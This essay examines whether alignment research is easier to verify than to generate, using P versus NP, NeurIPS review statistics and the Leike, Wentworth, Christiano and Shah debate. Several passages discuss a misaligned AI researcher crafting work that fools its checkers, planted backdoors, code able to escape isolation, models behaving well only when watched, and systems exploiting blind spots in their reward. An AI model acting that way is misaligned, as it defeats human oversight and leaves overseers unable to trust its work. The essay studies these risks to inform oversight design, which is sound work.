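# The P versus NP analogy for alignment research and where it breaks

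## What P versus NP says about finding and checking answers

The P versus NP problem, the best-known open question in theoretical computer science, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Sudoku, for example, filling in the grid can take an hour, but confirming that a completed grid obeys the rules takes seconds. Stephen Cook posed the question in 1971, Leonid Levin posed it independently in the Soviet Union, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that the question was still open on 28 November 2026.

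Some AI researchers see P versus NP as a model for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend, even when nobody is watching or the systems have become more capable than their overseers. Alignment research includes training methods, tests for hidden goals, tools for reading what happens inside a neural network, and theoretical work. Many in the field would like AI systems to do much of this research, but then a system that may itself be misaligned would be producing the work meant to make such systems safe. The analogy with P versus NP is one reply to this worry. If checking a piece of alignment research (verification) takes far less effort than producing it (generation), people could have a system they don't trust produce the research and then check it themselves.

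How much the mathematics can lend to that reply depends on what it says exactly, which is narrower than the popular summary.

### Decision problems, polynomial time and P

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind, such as "Is this whole number a perfect square?" "Is 144 a perfect square?" is one instance of that problem. Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its worst-case running time grows with the length of the input, n. They write T(n) for the largest number of steps the algorithm needs on any input of length n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed k, T(n) ≤ nᵏ + k for every n. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official statement of the prize question, uses this form. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. It includes recognising perfect squares and deciding whether every point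 in a network connects to every other.

The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth matters because exponential functions grow much faster as the input length n increases. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight, whereas adding just one to n doubles 2ⁿ.

### NP, witnesses and verifiers

NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a quick procedure can confirm. The evidence is a witness (Cook's word is "certificate") and the procedure is a verifier. Formally, a decision problem is in NP if there are a number k and a polynomial-time algorithm V such that, for every input x,

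x is a "yes" ⇔ there is a w with |w| ≤ |x|ᵏ and V(x, w) = 1,

where the bars stand for length. The limit on the length of w is there for a reason. Without it, the witness could be the full transcript of an exhaustive search, and a verifier that merely read the transcript would count as fast, since its running time would be modest relative to the enormous thing it was reading.

The double arrow guarantees that every "yes" has at least one witness and that for a "no" there is no string that V accepts. The second guarantee makes the definition attractive to anyone dealing with an untrusted source. It doesn't matter who supplied w, why, or how, because nothing a dishonest supplier could write would make V accept a false claim. The definition does not specify how much work it takes to find w.

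Every problem in P is also in NP, because the verifier can ignore w and solve the problem itself. Deciding whether a number is composite is a less trivial example of a problem in NP. The divisor 7 is a witness that 91 is composite, and one division confirms it. This problem is also in P, but the polynomial-time test can establish that a number is composite without producing a divisor, so quickly learning that an answer exists does not always provide the answer. Finding a divisor amounts to factoring, which Cook describes as probably beyond any polynomial-time algorithm. The widely used RSA encryption scheme relies on that difficulty.

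### A satisfiability problem with 60 variables

The standard example of an NP problem is satisfiability, in the version that computer scientists call 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", a literal being a true-or-false variable or its negation, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true at once. Cook gives a small instance, here with the letters changed:

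(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d).

Setting a and b to true and c and d to false satisfies all four clauses. The first and third are true because of a, the second because of b, and the fourth because of "not c". This assignment is a witness, and checking it against each clause is the verification.

An instance with 60 variables and 250 clauses has 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible assignments. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 36 years to try them all. Checking one assignment takes at most 750 look-ups, three for each clause, which a person could do by hand in an afternoon. Doubling the instance to 120 variables and 500 clauses only doubles the maximum number of look-ups, to 1,500, but it increases the search time at the same speed to about 4 × 10¹⁹ years.

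These figures are for brute force, and much faster methods exist. Modern satisfiability solvers discard whole regions of the search space as soon as they meet a contradiction. They solve a 60-variable instance immediately and often succeed on practical problems with tens of thousands of variables. Even for the worst possible formula, the proven bounds are much better than 2ⁿ. Cook quotes a bound of roughly 1.5ⁿ, which later work has lowered. Since 1.5⁶⁰ is about 3.7 × 10¹⁰, a search at a billion steps a second would take 37 seconds instead of 36 years, leaving aside smaller factors. The example still shows that, under brute force, the time needed to find an answer grows much faster than the time needed to check one. The P versus NP question is whether some cleverer method closes that gap on every formula of every size.

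P versus NP is stated in terms of yes-or-no questions, but a fast procedure that only reports whether a formula is satisfiable can also be used to find a satisfying assignment quickly. Someone with a 60-variable formula would first ask whether it is satisfiable. If it is, they would set the first variable to true and ask again, switching it to false if the answer is "no", then do the same for each remaining variable. After 61 questions, they would have a complete satisfying assignment. Cook notes that if P = NP, every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding witnesses.

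Cook proved in 1971 that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. For any problem in NP with verifier V, and any input x, a fast mechanical procedure can write a formula that describes the run of V on x, with the bits of the witness w as unknown variables. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some w makes V accept. Problems in NP that can stand in for all the others in this way are called NP-complete. Richard Karp added 20 more a year later, and the catalogue now contains many hundreds, including many scheduling and routing problems that industry would pay to solve.

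### Why a "no" can be harder to confirm

Giving a checker one assignment that fails does not establish that the 60-variable formula is unsatisfiable, since more than a billion billion others remain. When V rejects a string, it shows only that this string is not a witness. The definition of NP requires short evidence for every "yes" answer but not for "no" answers.

The counterpart to NP is coNP, the class of decision problems in which every "no" answer has a short witness that a polynomial-time verifier can confirm. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP, because a satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no. Deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment is also in coNP, because a single assignment that makes it false is a counterexample. Claims like these may be very hard to prove even though they are easy to refute once a counterexample is found.

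Some problems lie in both classes. Cook's example is deciding whether a number b has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a. For b = 143 and a = 12, the answer is yes, and the divisor 11 is the witness. For a = 10, the answer is no, and the complete factorisation 143 = 11 × 13 is short evidence for it. A checker multiplies the factors, confirms that both are prime, and sees that neither is below 10. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a short essay, mentions an example from optimisation, linear programs, for which a solver can output a certificate that its solution is the best possible, so a phone could check a solution that a large machine had to compute.

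In these cases the structure of the problem provides a short proof that nothing was overlooked. Nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short for unsatisfiable formulas. A solver that reports "unsatisfiable" can print a log of its deductions for a second program to check, but for some formulas every log of the kinds now in use is astronomically long. Most theorists suspect that this is unavoidable, which is the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP. Cook gives an equivalent statement in logic, that no formal proof system has short proofs for all the formulas that are true under every assignment. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP, because an algorithm that decides a question quickly decides its negation just as quickly. But P = NP is not known to follow from NP = coNP, so a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether every "no" has a short proof.

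### What P ≠ NP would mean, and what it would not

P ≠ NP would mean that at least one problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm. By Cook's theorem, 3-SAT would then have none either. For every correct algorithm and every polynomial time limit, there would be formulas on which the algorithm takes longer than that limit. P ≠ NP is so hard to prove because it is a claim about all possible algorithms, including those nobody has thought of yet.

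No one has proved that P and NP differ. Theorists had long relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted this hypothesis with a subexponential algorithm. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that subexponential does not mean polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. For example, a hypothetical running time of 2 to the power √n comes to about 10³⁰ steps for n = 10,000. That is far less than 2ⁿ, a number with about three thousand digits, but far more than n³, which is 10¹². GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof within hours and that the new method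 has little practical use for now. Both companies had checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step, but no person had yet worked through the whole of either.

The theorist Scott Aaronson accepted the refutation. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97 per cent before that result and 95 per cent after it. He raised it to 96 per cent when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, on 23 November, that VP ≠ VNP. This counterpart of P ≠ NP concerns the difficulty of computing algebraic expressions, and as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out, it does not by itself yield P ≠ NP. A day later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. That is an expert's hunch, and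 any statement about the problem's status should be dated.

Proving P ≠ NP would still reveal less about everyday difficulty than people tend to assume, because the conjecture concerns worst cases. Stephen Cook allows that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs. The theorist Russell Impagliazzo named such a world Heuristica. The inputs people meet in practice are often not the worst ones. For example, finding the shortest tour through a set of places is a classic hard problem, but Bill Cook (no relation) and his colleagues found a walking route past 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists.

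The conjecture also concerns how the number of steps grows with input size, which is a poor guide to how long any single task takes. An algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet as Cook observes, it could never finish on an input of length 10. An exponential algorithm may be practical at n = 40. A proof that P = NP might therefore change little in practice, because it could show that a polynomial algorithm exists without supplying one, or supply one too slow to use. So checking a given job can take much less work than doing it, whether or not P = NP. For example, if finding an answer takes n⁵⁰ steps and checking it takes n², checking is far faster even though both are polynomial.

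The conjecture compares finding with checking only for problems that have a fast verifier, and many problems have none. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether an arbitrary computer program will ever halt. The definition of NP also limits the verifier to reading the witness, whereas interactive proofs let it question the source of the witness.

### Three things one might be asked to check

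Cook writes that if P = NP and the algorithm were practical, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, because correct formal proofs are easy to recognise. He thinks similar remarks apply outside mathematics, to designing aircraft wings, devising physical theories and composing music, provided somebody first finds an efficient way to recognise a good result. This condition can't be stated for alignment research until it is clear what the result is, and there are at least three candidates.

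Suppose a team trains a small classifier to read a language model's internal activity and flag statements that the model internally represents as false. The team reports that the classifier caught 95 per cent of such statements in a test. This report is a research result, a claim about what happened in an experiment or, in theoretical work, about what follows from certain assumptions. To check it, a reviewer can ask for the code and data, rerun the experiment, find out how the team decided which statements the model represented as false, and consider whether the numbers support the conclusion.

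The team then suggests penalising future models during training whenever the classifier flags a lie, so that they learn to be honest. This is a proposed alignment method, which combines a procedure for building systems with the claim that those systems will turn out as intended. The claim covers models that nobody has built, some of which may be much more capable than any the team could test. The method may fail even if the research result is entirely correct. A penalised model could learn to stop lying or to lie in ways the classifier misses, and the 95 per cent figure can't be used to predict which.

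Finally, a company follows the recipe and has a model ready for release. It then needs to know whether this model, with these weights, is safe for its intended use. Even if the recipe is sound, the model may be unsafe, because an engineer may have put a bug in the training code or later training may have undone the recipe's effect. One model that behaves well is also weak evidence that the recipe works, because the model might have behaved well without it, or might behave well only in the situations that someone thought to test.

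The formal definition fits some research claims much better than others. It fits exactly when the result is a theorem with a formal proof: x is the statement, w is the proof, and V is a proof checker such as Lean. An experimental result has no such V, though rerunning the code checks part of it. For claims like "this recipe produces honest models" or "this model is safe to release", someone would first have to specify what V should compute.

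## The case that alignment research is easier to check than to produce

Nobody has written a verifier for claims like "this recipe produces honest models", and the best-known case for handing alignment research to AI systems doesn't rely on one. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team and now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, made that case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues from experience that people in many fields find it easier to judge work than to do it, and he expects the same of alignment research. He has since qualified and partly reworked the argument.

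### What the checking is for

By 2022, Leike thought people needed to build only a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system that does alignment research well enough to speed up further progress. He had earlier thought people would have to solve the whole problem themselves. The system could be narrow, with no internet connection, persistent memory or long-term goals, and it would have to be aligned only well enough for this job. People would spend their time checking its work and would discard whatever they couldn't check rigorously. Carlsmith adopts the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he uses "alignment MVP" to mean safely automating such research at or above the level of top human experts.

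In the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that an automated alignment researcher would first work out how to align "the next iteration of itself", which could then take on harder problems. He wanted AI systems eventually to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks, with people doing the rest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a similar plan. People would confirm that one generation of research agents is not scheming, then use those agents to build the safety case for the next.

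In Leike's plan, people's verdicts would determine which research anyone acts on and would also train the system, by rewarding it for work that people rate highly. Leike's preferred version, recursive reward modelling, adds AI assistants that help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. Training on verdicts makes flaws in checking more serious, because a system rewarded by a checker with a blind spot will tend to learn to exploit the blind spot. Leike accepts that optimising any measure of good alignment research too hard will yield work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He thinks such measures can still be useful for a while.

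### From satisfiability to peer review

Leike starts his list of examples with formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and for satisfiability, graph problems and proof search, checking a solution also takes less computation in practice than finding one with known algorithms.

Leike's next example is sports and games. Most spectators can tell who is ahead in a football match and who is playing well, though few could play at that level. Leike argues that any game worth watching must have this property, because it would otherwise be dull. That seems right, but people invented these games and kept the ones they could follow, whereas nobody designed alignment research to be easy for an audience to follow.

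His third example is consumer products. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, even on qualities that are hard to measure, such as how a phone feels in the hand. Leike also gives a counterexample, nutritional supplements. Many lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, and some are contaminated, but buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out, so many poor products stay on the market. Alignment methods may be more like supplements than phones. People notice a phone's bad battery within days, but a method that taught a model to behave well only when observed could look successful for a long time.

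Leike then considers jobs, where companies can't spend as much effort evaluating an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If these limited evaluations carried no information, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that didn't evaluate anyone should be outperforming those that did. This supports the modest conclusion that evaluating employees with limited effort is better than not evaluating them at all. But managers mostly judge people who aren't trying to sabotage the company, they can watch results over years, and the company can usually survive a bad hire.

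Leike's last example is academic research, which he calls "notoriously difficult" to evaluate. Funding agencies often rely on non-experts, researchers have learned to inflate their citation counts, and a lot of poor work gets funded. But he finds a strong signal in peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept them and, as he puts it, 94 per cent of the time on accepting those good enough for a talk or a "spotlight". He grants that none of his examples implies that alignment research is easier to check than to produce, though he thinks they point strongly that way. Peer review is the only example for which he gives numbers, and it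 is the closest to alignment research, much of which is ordinary machine-learning work.

### What the NeurIPS committees agreed on

In 2021, the NeurIPS programme chairs picked 10 per cent of submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, without telling the committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*). Of these papers, 882 were still under review when the first reviews went out, and the two committees made the same decision on 679 of them, or 77.0 per cent.

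Two committees that drew lots would also have agreed on most papers, because they would both have rejected most papers. If each accepts a share p at random, they agree on a share

p² + (1 − p)².

The committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on 64.9 per cent of papers, both accepting about 5 per cent and both rejecting about 60 per cent. The real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement. The conference had run a smaller experiment in 2014, with a 25 per cent acceptance rate for the duplicated papers, and found much the same result.

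| Decision | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 (166 papers) | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Accept or reject, 2021 (882 papers) | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Talk or spotlight, 2021 (882 papers) | 94.6% | 94.1% |

The 2021 figure includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which count as agreement because neither committee accepted them. Without these papers, agreement falls to 73.4 per cent and chance agreement to 61.3 per cent, so the gap between them hardly changes.

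Leike's 94 per cent is much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. His figure appears to come from counting the 834 of 882 papers on which the committees made the same choice, and nearly all of those were papers that neither chose. Picking the same numbers of papers at random would have given 94.1 per cent. Each committee rejected outright more than half of the other's spotlights, although a reader could easily take the 94 per cent to mean that one committee almost always accepted what the other had rated highly.

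The two committees still agreed more often than chance would predict. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49 per cent chance of acceptance by the other, against 15 per cent for a paper that the first committee rejected. Leike says that agreement no better than chance should count as evidence against automating alignment research, so this result gives his position some support, though it is weak. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), the full report on the experiment, estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. Beygelzimer and colleagues also warn that a much more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices, and people choosing one alignment method for their next system would have to be very selective.

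Agreement is also a poor measure of correctness. Two committees may agree because a paper is sound, because both like the topic, or because both missed the same mistake. When the chairs asked committee members about the papers on which they had split, about half of the answers said the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for a "fatal flaw" after one committee had accepted them, but nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed.

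The 12 hours are the time it takes to form an informed opinion about a paper. Finding out whether its results hold can take far longer, since someone may have to rerun the experiments. The 12 hours also leave out the years reviewers spent learning what to look for.

### If nobody could check a solution

Leike's second argument doesn't rest on peer review. If alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else to use the solution, because nobody else would know whether it was any good. Every company building advanced AI would have to solve the problem for itself. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk that restates his case, Leike calls this prospect "kind of rough and also weird" and says it makes him hopeful about his approach.

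The argument challenges the view that alignment research should be left to humans because nobody can check what an AI system produces. Human researchers have to check each other's work too, and if they can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, keeping AI systems out of the field won't fix that.

Leike's argument shows that a world in which alignment research wasn't easier to check than to produce would be a bad one, but we may live in that world. His 2022 essay gives some evidence that we do, at least for theoretical work, since he writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any conceptual piece counts as real progress. The argument is also a little too strong as he states it. If a solution took 20 researcher-years to find and 20 more to check, checking it would be very expensive, but a second company could still do it without having the original idea.

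People can also be convinced by a proposal without having a reliable way to check it. They often accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, so a bad proposal might spread just as easily as a good one. Researchers also rely on trust when they judge each other's work. A human researcher may make honest mistakes, but she is unlikely to have designed her proposal to look safe and then fail, and her colleagues can ask how she arrived at it and consider her record. They can't extend the same trust to an AI system whose goals are in doubt. Leike's argument concerns only the checks that colleagues need, which may be too weak for research by an AI system.

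### "Easier" and "easy"

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is the other researcher most often associated with the view that checking is easier. He argues from everyday delegation. People benefit enormously from work they could not have done themselves, and judging it usually takes much less effort than doing it. Someone who cannot make a water bottle can still tell whether one leaks. In a 2022 debate with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Christiano accepted that fooling a judge who takes only a quick look is easier than doing good work. He thought that when the judge has plenty of time and the help of well-informed critics, good work soon becomes easier than fooling the judge, though how soon depends on the kind of work.

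Wentworth thinks this is not true of ordinary life. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers his keyboard, chair, refrigerator and other possessions. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, he adjusts to an awkward angle between chair and screen without noticing, and his neck gets sore much later. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way, because people don't know what to pay attention to.

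Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that Wentworth was attacking a different claim. Shah and Christiano hold that verification is *easier* than generation, whereas the post is about whether verification is *easy*. To Shah, a hidden flaw in a refrigerator is relevant only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another commenter added that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy and considers it hard to judge whether someone is good at their job. Christiano did not reply. According to one comment, he had withdrawn from public debate about AI safety after joining the US government.

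Shah is right about what the claim says, but how much it helps depends on how much easier checking is than producing. If AI labour cost nothing and people checked everything at Leike's ratio of 12 hours of checking to 1,000 hours of production, the same number of people could get through about 83 times as much research. If checking took a quarter of the effort of production, they could get through only four times as much. Even a favourable ratio doesn't show how many bad results checkers will miss in the time they have. If a safety method takes 1,000 days to develop and 300 days to check properly, but a company allows only 30 days for checking, the company won't know whether the method works, even though checking it is easier than developing it.

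Wentworth also argued in his replies that people can't safely outsource the alignment of a system if even one of its properties is both necessary for their survival and hard to check. He named strategic deception as a likely candidate. Similarly, buyers can easily test whether a chair is comfortable for ten minutes, so manufacturers can get that right and still sell chairs that cause sore necks.

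Shah doesn't think the case for delegating alignment research to AI systems depends on checking being easier than producing. He imagines that people have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and must align systems four times as smart. If they failed to align the first systems, he argues, more research by humans alone probably wouldn't have saved them, so they lose little by delegating. If they succeeded, help from those systems can only improve their chances with the next ones. The argument treats the pace of AI progress as fixed. If people could slow it down, they could also wait until they understood the first systems better. Shah agrees that the difficulty of checking matters for whether to work on slowing progress.

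In a later post under the name rohinmshah, he compares AI-driven alignment research to hiring. He wants to hire people more competent than he is, and he accepts the risk that someone's work will look good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He thinks this risk is more severe with AI.

### The exceptions Leike grants

Leike does not claim that checking is always easier. You can write your own signature more easily than anyone can decide whether a given squiggle is yours. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of characters, are another exception. Anyone can run one on a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to tell from the string alone whether it came from a picture of a dog.

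This exception is less troubling than it looks, because the checker in the example has no witness. If the producer also supplies the picture, the checker can hash it and compare the two strings. An audience member at Leike's talk pointed out that digital signatures even favour the checker, since anyone can verify one but producing one takes a secret key. Researchers could likewise require an AI system to show its working and reject anything without evidence.

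Work designed to deceive is a more serious problem. Leike thinks it may be much harder to check than honest work, though perhaps still easier to check than to produce. He mentions Go programs that play better than any human yet have simple weaknesses an opponent can exploit. His example from alignment is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Someone can plant one by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this could read the training code carefully and approve it.

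Software is often easy to check because people can try it out. The last exception is code that they must review before running, because it may contain a trojan or be able to escape its isolated environment. Leike cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. He concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than checking it for a hidden flaw. Malicious research and untrusted code are also people's main worries about a misaligned researcher, so the principle has the least support in the cases that are most important to the plan.

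Leike's remedy is to give the checkers AI assistance. He observes in his talk that people can often confirm a bug they would never have found, if someone names the line and the input that triggers it. He arranges tasks in levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, and level-two tasks with an assistant trained on level-one tasks. Each further level uses assistants trained on the level below. Level-two alignment research would have no flaws that people could confirm once an assistant pointed them out. He cites an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. But he says he doesn't know how to tell which level a task is on, and that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant. When an assistant reports no bugs, people have nothing to confirm and have to take its word.

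### Leike's position in 2026

By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment than ever, but he put less weight on the idea that people can simply judge the research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he describes automated alignment research as "a hard fuzzy task", where a fuzzy task is one without clear criteria for success. His team spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise such tasks and made little progress. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable labels didn't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve.

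Leike still expects automation to work, because researchers have found ways to score many parts of the field. In an automated audit, for example, one model puts another into situations such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave, and a third model judges the result. He calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. For other parts of the field, he suggests that researchers could write a scoring rubric and keep refining it until it was hard to cheat. Models that lack research taste, meaning a sense of which questions and results matter, could still try many ideas. People could then filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

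This argument differs from the one Leike made in 2022. Checking a score is easy, but someone still has to decide whether a high score means that a model is aligned. Leike expects that to become much harder once people no longer understand what their models are doing. He writes that alignment work would then feel like improving the score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

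For the first automated researchers, he relies on people reading the work. They should be able to follow what a human-level system is doing, since alignment research is their own field. He cautioned that alignment was still "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agree that the serious difficulties begin with systems smarter than people.

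Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". For that reason, his team had set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge well by themselves. He wants these systems to start by finding better ways to check their work.

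## The objection that NP contains only problems that are easy to check

Leike's examples of easy checking begin with satisfiability and proof search. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth objects to drawing a general lesson from such problems. They belong to NP, and a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. Many problems in NP are probably easier to check than to solve, but finding them there teaches us nothing about problems outside NP.

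Wentworth thinks the accurate lesson is that checking is easier than solving for problems that are easy to check. Even this slightly overstates the result, since NP includes everything in P, and P ≠ NP would mean only that at least one easily checked problem has no fast solution. Anyone applying the lesson to alignment research would first have to show that good research comes with short evidence that a fast procedure can confirm, which is the point in dispute.

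Some problems probably have no such evidence. One example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position, when the board can be any size. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this, whether or not P equals NP, and they don't expect there to be a short witness that can be checked quickly either. Naming White's winning move wouldn't be enough, because the checker would still have to consider every reply by Black, every answer to each reply, and so on.

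Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that delegating alignment work to AI would make "total sense" to him if he thought checking was generally easy.

### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample, in which generation is easier than verification, is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. Verification means deciding whether a given program halts, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

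The proof, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, supposes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. Call the algorithm H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always answers "halts" or "runs for ever", and it is always right. Someone could then use H to write a new program, D, which works as follows:

1. D receives the text of a program p.
2. D asks H whether p halts when its input is its own text.
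3. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.

Suppose D receives its own text as input. If H outputs that D halts on this input, D loops for ever, and if H outputs that D runs for ever, D halts. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong, so no such algorithm exists.

Running a program and waiting can show that it halts, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might still stop later. A halting program has a witness of a sort, the full record of its run. But the definition of NP limits the length of a witness, and no computable limit based on a program's length is large enough for all of these records.

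Aaronson describes a similar difficulty with mathematical proofs in *P vs. NP for Dummies*. Someone who has searched for a proof and failed has no general way to tell whether none exists or they haven't searched far enough. Limiting the search to proofs of up to a million symbols makes it finite, but that still leaves about 2 to the power of a million candidates, far too many to try. P versus NP is about this limited kind of search. Wentworth's example has no such limit, so checking is impossible, not just slow.

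A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested an example that doesn't depend on impossibility. A semiprime is a product of two primes, and making one takes a single multiplication, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone who is given only 8,633 and tries dividing it by the primes in order will reach 89 on the 24th attempt. If the two primes have 1,000 digits each, this method needs more than 10⁹⁹⁵ attempts, and no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough to find them in practice.

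*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* uses a product of two 1,000-digit primes to make the opposite point, since anyone who receives the primes can confirm them in a split second. The examples are compatible because "generation" means something different in each. Another commenter distinguished finding a solution to a given problem from finding a problem that has a given solution. P versus NP concerns the first task, while Wentworth's programmer does the second, since she can pick any program she likes.

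### Sending the work back

Christiano replied to Wentworth that most people's intuitions about checking come from everyday experience, not from P versus NP. He took the halting example to show only that making something with a certain property can be easier than judging whether a borderline case has it. For example, a person can easily make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall by making it 12 inches tall. But checking that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough requires very precise instruments and a decision about what counts as the height of a pile, so Christiano's solution is to ask for a taller one.

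The same reply works for programs. Suppose a client asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. This program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. The client can reject it and ask for another without having to determine whether they are.

Other commenters made this more precise. One pointed out that in complexity theory, verifying means checking a proof, and Wentworth's programmer hadn't supplied one. The client could insist on a proof that the program halts and reject any proof she found too hard. Another suggested accepting very simple programs, those with no loops and no functions that call themselves. Websites already do something similar. Most don't let visitors post raw HTML, because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML. They offer a simpler format such as Markdown, in which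 harm is much easier to rule out.

The test for loops rejects almost all useful software, and any stricter or looser test must also reject some good programs. Suppose a cautious checker always finishes, returns either "halts" or "don't know", and is never wrong when it returns "halts". Suppose it replaces H, and D stops whenever the checker returns "don't know". If the checker returned "halts" for D running on its own text, D would loop and the checker would be wrong. So it must return "don't know", and D stops. Every cautious checker therefore fails to approve some program that halts.

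In complexity theory, such a checker is called sound, because it never accepts a false claim, but incomplete, because it doesn't accept every true one. Turing proved that no checker for the halting problem can be both sound and complete. People who delegate research need soundness but can manage without completeness, since they lose only the good work they reject.

### Cases that an adversary chooses

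Wentworth didn't think sending unclear work back was enough. He thought the halting example was really about adversaries, since a checker that must work on every input must also work on inputs chosen to defeat it. A misaligned system could look for work that would fool both the formal test and the person checking it. She sends back only what seems unclear to her, so the system would give her something that seemed clear but was wrong.

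Hard cases are easy to make. Aaronson notes in *Reasons to believe*, an older post, that the satisfiability solvers of the time did surprisingly well on some kinds of formula but failed on those derived from factoring. Anyone can make such a formula by multiplying two large primes and encoding as clauses the claim that the product has factors. Whoever makes the formula knows a satisfying assignment that the solver can't find. A careful checker can avoid being fooled by demanding the assignment, but good average performance offers little protection when someone else chooses the cases.

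Checking can be hard even when the producer isn't malicious. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that every available verifier is only a proxy for what people want and that training widens the gap between the two.

Christiano granted that someone could write code with a subtle trap, so that a program that seems obviously to run forever actually stops. But he pointed out that Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether such a trap would fool a person. He also strongly expected that if someone showed him the trap, he would see it and no longer think it obvious that the program runs forever. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is very hard to confirm even when someone has correctly reported it.

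Wentworth answered that he wouldn't expect to notice such cases if they existed, so their apparent absence was very weak evidence. He suggested looking at a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs. Christiano had looked at some results from a related contest, for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Christiano also thought the question was easier to study than Wentworth allowed. Researchers could look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and a sceptic who couldn't follow a report of a security hole could watch someone break in through it.

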